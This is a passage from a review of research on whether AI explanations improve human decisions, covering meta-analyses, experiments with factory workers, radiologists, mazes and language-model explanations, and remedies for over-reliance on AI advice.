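In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined 33 studies of decisions that were either right or wrong. People who received an AI's advice with an explanation did clearly better than people who decided alone, with a standardised mean difference of 0.52 (95 per cent interval 0.28 to 0.76). But their advantage over people who received the advice without an explanation was only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16), so most of the benefit came from the advice. In the earlier example of loan officers, an advantage of 0.09 meant about one more right decision in every 100 applications.

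Even this figure is probably too high. Haag rated the risk that each study's design had distorted its result, for example because the researchers didn't describe how they assigned people to groups, or dropped many participants from the analysis. The SMD for adding explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 (not significant) in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall SMD falls to 0.07, and its interval just includes zero (−0.01 to 0.15).

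The type of explanation made no significant difference. Compared with advice alone, the SMD was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so they may still be useful in some tasks.

### What the averages leave out

The effect of adding explanations varied between studies, and Haag estimates that about half of this variation reflects real differences rather than chance. Much of the variation came from five of the 68 comparisons. In an earlier meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found a similar average effect (0.07), which was not significant. They estimated that the true effect in a new study could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. For the loan officers, that would range from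 6 percentage points worse to 7 points better. The range is wide partly because this comparison included only 11 results from about 1,000 people.

Haag also had to leave out many experiments to make the results comparable. The analysis covers only classification, so it excludes tasks such as estimating the price of a flat. It also excludes experiments in which the same people worked with and without explanations, and those in which people saw explanations only after deciding, to help them learn for the next case. The only outcome is the share of right decisions, so an average effect near zero could mean that explanations did nothing, or that they made people follow both good and bad advice more often.

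A 2024 review of 74 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reached a more pessimistic result with a different comparison. It compared people who worked with an AI with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reports that the combination did worse on average by this standard. The combination tended to do better when people were more accurate than the AI and worse when the AI was more accurate, and explanations did not change this.

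These results are compatible with Haag's. The experiment with photographs of meals showed that people given explanations can do much better than people alone, slightly better than people given only the AI's recommendation, and still no better than the AI alone.

Berger and colleagues reanalysed the 74 studies to check whether participants had a chance to learn. Only ten studies told participants the right answer after each case. People who received explanations without this feedback did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (SMD −0.31, −0.48 to −0.11). When people received both, the estimate was 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48). Feedback without explanations made no clear difference. This suggests that people need to see outcomes to learn which explanations accompany good advice.

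However, the favourable estimate comes from only 24 results, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback, and its interval includes zero. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have had better results for another reason, such as an easier task.

### Explanations that made people follow the AI

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that following the AI more often would not by itself raise accuracy. Participants answered questions from the American law school admission test and judged reviews of books and beer.

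Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) summarise this and a similar experiment in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. People were no more accurate with explanations than with the recommendation alone. Explanations seemed to make people follow the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, even if a person had written the explanation. When the AI was wrong, people did worse than they would have done without it.

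### Heatmaps for factory workers and radiologists

The clearest evidence that explanations help comes from two experiments with experts. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues asked 48 workers at a Siemens factory to find defects in 200 pictures of circuit boards, and 113 American radiologists to find lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw an AI's score from 0 to 100 for each picture. Half of each group, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap marking the suspicious areas.

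The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on normal pictures and accuracy on those with a defect or lesion. Only 14 per cent of the pictures showed a defect or lesion, so people could have scored well on plain accuracy, but not on balanced accuracy, by calling every picture normal. The plain accuracy in the table can be calculated from the other reported figures.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
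|---|---|---|---|
| **Factory workers** | | | |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Followed right advice | 93.5% | 98.6% | |
| Overruled wrong advice | 86.4% | 96.9% | |
| Plain accuracy | 93% | 99% | 98% |
| **Radiologists** | | | |
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Followed right advice | 72.4% | 82.1% | |
| Overruled wrong advice | 57.7% | 50.8% | |
| Plain accuracy | 71% | 79% | 90% |

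With the heatmaps, the factory workers improved on every performance measure and worked just as fast. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with lay people recruited online, balanced accuracy rose by 6.3 percentage points, almost as much as the workers' 7.7. Most of the benefit therefore didn't require expertise, perhaps because everyone also saw a picture of a faultless board and could compare the marked area with it.

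The radiologists' result is less clear. With heatmaps, they overruled wrong advice less often, so their improvement came entirely from following correct advice more often. They found 90.4 per cent of the lesions with or without heatmaps but raised fewer false alarms with them. The AI found only 71.4 per cent, which gave the radiologists a slightly higher balanced accuracy. But they wrongly flagged so many healthy patients that their plain accuracy was 11 percentage points lower than the AI's. A hospital that worries more about missed lesions than unnecessary scans may still prefer the radiologists.

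Neither experiment provides much evidence about how people respond to wrong advice. The reported accuracy figures imply that the AI was wrong on only five pictures in each experiment. Among factory workers, heatmaps prevented about ten mistakes per person on the pictures that the AI had judged correctly, but only about half a mistake on the five it had got wrong. The radiologists' apparent decline amounts to about a third of one picture per person.

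### Making advice cheaper to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues studied when explanations help people reject wrong advice from an AI. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the risk of accepting a mistake. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to use it. For example, adding up the calories in a list of ingredients is no easier than estimating a meal's calories from a photograph.

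Suppose a wrong decision is as bad for a loan officer as 30 minutes of extra work, and the AI is wrong on 20 per cent of applications. Accepting its advice unchecked is then as bad, on average, as 6 minutes of extra work per application. If she needs 10 minutes to assess an application herself and 8 minutes to check the explanation, she does best to accept the advice. A clearer explanation that takes 3 minutes to check would make checking worthwhile, assuming that it reveals every mistake. Checking would also become worthwhile if a wrong decision were twice as bad, because accepting unchecked advice would then be equivalent to 12 minutes of extra work. But if she can assess an easy application herself in 4 minutes, she has no reason to accept advice blindly, even without an explanation.

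The researchers tested these predictions in five experiments with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong advice equally often with and without explanations. On harder mazes, those with explanations accepted it less often. Over-reliance also fell more when explanations were easier to understand, and fell when the researchers paid more for right answers. In the last experiment, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand and on explanations of harder mazes.

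These experiments deliberately varied the difficulty, the explanations and the payment, so they are stronger evidence about causes than a comparison of separate studies. However, a maze is an unusually favourable task. Following a proposed route to the end is much easier than finding one and shows whether it is right, whereas few decisions at work can be checked so easily and conclusively.

### Explanations written by language models

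Fluent explanations from language models are easy to read but do not necessarily make a recommendation easier to check. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested such explanations on 320 people. Participants used a few facts to predict either whether a person's income was above a certain level or whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, supplied its own predictions, which were right about 70 per cent of the time. A quarter of the participants saw only GPT-4o's prediction. The others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

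Accuracy did not differ significantly between these groups. People given neutral explanations followed the AI more often than people given none. In an unplanned analysis that separated right and wrong predictions, explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. With 80 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences between two groups of about 0.44 SMD or larger, so it doesn't rule out a gain as small as Haag's average.

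The experiment on used cars in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* did find a gain. Its 240 participants judged whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right for 75 per cent of the cars. Adding an explanation to a single recommendation raised the share of right decisions from 61.8 to 63.9 per cent. Among participants who also saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the technical data, explanations raised the share from 63.1 to 66.9 per cent. These are the gains in appropriate reliance mentioned earlier, and participants did not get better at rejecting wrong advice. The effect of explanations, combined across the two comparisons, was only just significant.

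All four groups would have done better by always following the AI. Participants overruled it in 30.5 per cent of their decisions, and in about two thirds of those cases they replaced a right answer with a wrong one. So anything that makes people more willing to follow this AI is likely to raise their accuracy, and the gain doesn't show that the explanations helped people understand the price of a car.

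In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants saw an AI's verdict on a factual claim and decided whether to use it or do more research. To check the verdict, they could open the two documents the AI had based it on. Some also read an explanation of the verdict, and others an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain.

Participants named the documents as their most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong and whether or not they had an explanation. They used the documents less when they had an explanation, but returned to them when the explanation seemed weak. People who trusted the AI more tended to rely on its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied on the documents. These findings are evidence of what people value, and in the experiment with meals, what people valued was a poor guide to what improved their decisions.

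In a pilot, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true and set no time limit. Several participants concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI, so the researchers changed the question to ask about using the AI's verdict and allowed five minutes per claim. With enough time and good documents, people may not need an explanation of the AI's verdict.

### Persuasion, effort or verification

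Explanations often fail, possibly because they persuade people whether or not the advice is right. This fits the experiments by Bansal and colleagues and by Marusich and colleagues. In the used-car experiment, people were also more willing to follow the AI when they could see that its two separate verdicts agreed. The researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was no sign of accuracy, but participants treated it as one. Showing the separate verdicts lowered the rejection rate for wrong advice from 41.9 to 35.8 per cent.

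But persuasion can't be the whole reason. If it were, the extremely persuasive explanations should have increased reliance the most. Instead, reliance appeared to level off, and people took longer to decide. Marusich and colleagues suspect that participants didn't find these explanations convincing. Persuasion also doesn't explain why people with explanations rejected more wrong advice in the harder mazes.

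Effort better explains the maze results. It also fits the behaviour of Warren and colleagues' participants, who opened the documents less often when they had a summary. But some tasks would remain hard to check even with more effort. For example, a loan officer who spends all day on one application still cannot find out whether the applicant will repay.

The central argument of *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) is that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification with any explanation. A faithful and easily understood account of how the model reached its answer may still not help anyone verify that answer. The table compares this argument with the experiments.

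| Task | What people can check | Rejection of wrong advice with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Hard mazes | Whether a route reaches the exit | Better |
| Circuit boards | Whether the marked part looks faulty | Better |
| Chest X-rays | Whether the marked area looks like a lesion | No better |
| Used cars | Whether the reasons fit the photographs and data | No better |
| Income and course results | Whether the reasons fit the listed facts | Apparently worse |

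The pattern mostly supports Fok and Weld. In the first two tasks, people can check the answer, while in the last two they can check only the reasons. A true statement about a student's study time does not show whether the student passed. The X-rays fit less well, since a radiologist should be able to judge a marked area. But shadows are often ambiguous, and a heatmap may not help when the AI has missed a lesion. Tasks are also easy to fit into such a table after seeing the results. A stronger test would classify new tasks by how easily people can verify the answers before running the experiments.

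People can verify answers to the law school test questions from the text, but doing so may take as long as answering the questions unaided. An explanation is therefore most likely to help people catch mistakes when it lets them verify an answer with clearly less effort than doing the task alone.

The "only" in Fok and Weld's thesis is too strong if "useful" means any gain in accuracy. The radiologists became more accurate because they followed correct advice more often, although they did not reject wrong advice more often. The thesis is more convincing about complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone, because people who can't tell when the AI is wrong have little chance of improving on a good AI.

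A loan officer can check some of the data behind a prediction of repayment, such as arrears that might be a clerical error, but not the prediction itself. Explanations may therefore help her find wrong data even if they don't help her recognise a wrong prediction based on correct data. The experiments described here did not test this separately.

### Remedies for over-reliance

One remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's advice. The experiments on flat prices suggested that this can prevent a harm otherwise caused by showing people the model's numbers. It is a form of cognitive forcing, in which a system is designed to make people think before they can accept a recommendation. Another form makes them wait for the explanation.

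Vasconcelos and colleagues, however, describe an experiment in which forcing people to think reduced their reliance on right advice as well as wrong advice. Suppose an AI is right about 80 of 100 loan applications. An officer follows the right advice 76 times and rejects the wrong advice 6 times, so she makes 82 right decisions. If she has to decide before seeing the advice, she might follow the right advice 70 times and reject the wrong advice 12 times, which again makes 82 right decisions. The lender gains only if wrongly following the AI costs more than wrongly overruling it. People in the experiment also performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so a lender that chose a design by asking its officers might reject the one that most improves their decisions.

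Feedback looks promising in the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, but when Marusich and colleagues told participants after every decision whether they had been right, explanations still didn't raise accuracy. Twenty decisions may have been too few to learn from, or the explanations may have contained nothing that distinguished good advice from bad. In the three studies for which they had data on individual decisions, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow a better AI only when informative signals were available, so feedback can't make up for an explanation that looks the same whether the AI is right or wrong.

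A lender could train its officers on old applications whose outcomes it already knows, so that they don't have to wait for new loans to be repaid or default. To test this, it could give explanations to half of the officers, give feedback to half of those with explanations and half of those without, and then test everyone on new applications without feedback. This would separate the effects of explanations and feedback, which the existing studies don't.

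A simpler remedy is to show how uncertain the advice is. Marusich and colleagues report that in their earlier work, people made better decisions when they saw a prediction with information about its uncertainty than when they saw the prediction alone. They also cite an experiment in which a permanent warning about a language model's reliability tended to improve appropriate reliance, while other measures reduced over-reliance but slowed people down. A permanent warning can make people more careful, but they can't use it to identify which answers to doubt because it is the same for every answer.

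Links to sources could help people check individual answers. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when it listed its sources. But participants opened a source only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. The presence of reputable sources may have influenced them more than the content did, and a bad answer can also link to a reputable source. Placing the relevant passages next to the answer, as Warren and colleagues did with their documents, makes checking easier.

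The most radical proposal, called evaluative AI, is to stop recommending an answer. The system presents the evidence for and against each option and leaves the decision to the person. For an applicant with a steady income who is in arrears, it would list the income as a reason to approve and the arrears as a reason to refuse. Bansal and colleagues tested a related idea, in which some explanations covered the AI's two most likely answers, and found no gain over the recommendation alone. Their participants still saw which answer the AI preferred, so the study did not fully test evaluative AI. Removing the recommendation would prevent officers from accepting it blindly. The lender might also lose much of the improvement over unaided decisions, because most of that improvement came from the recommendation.
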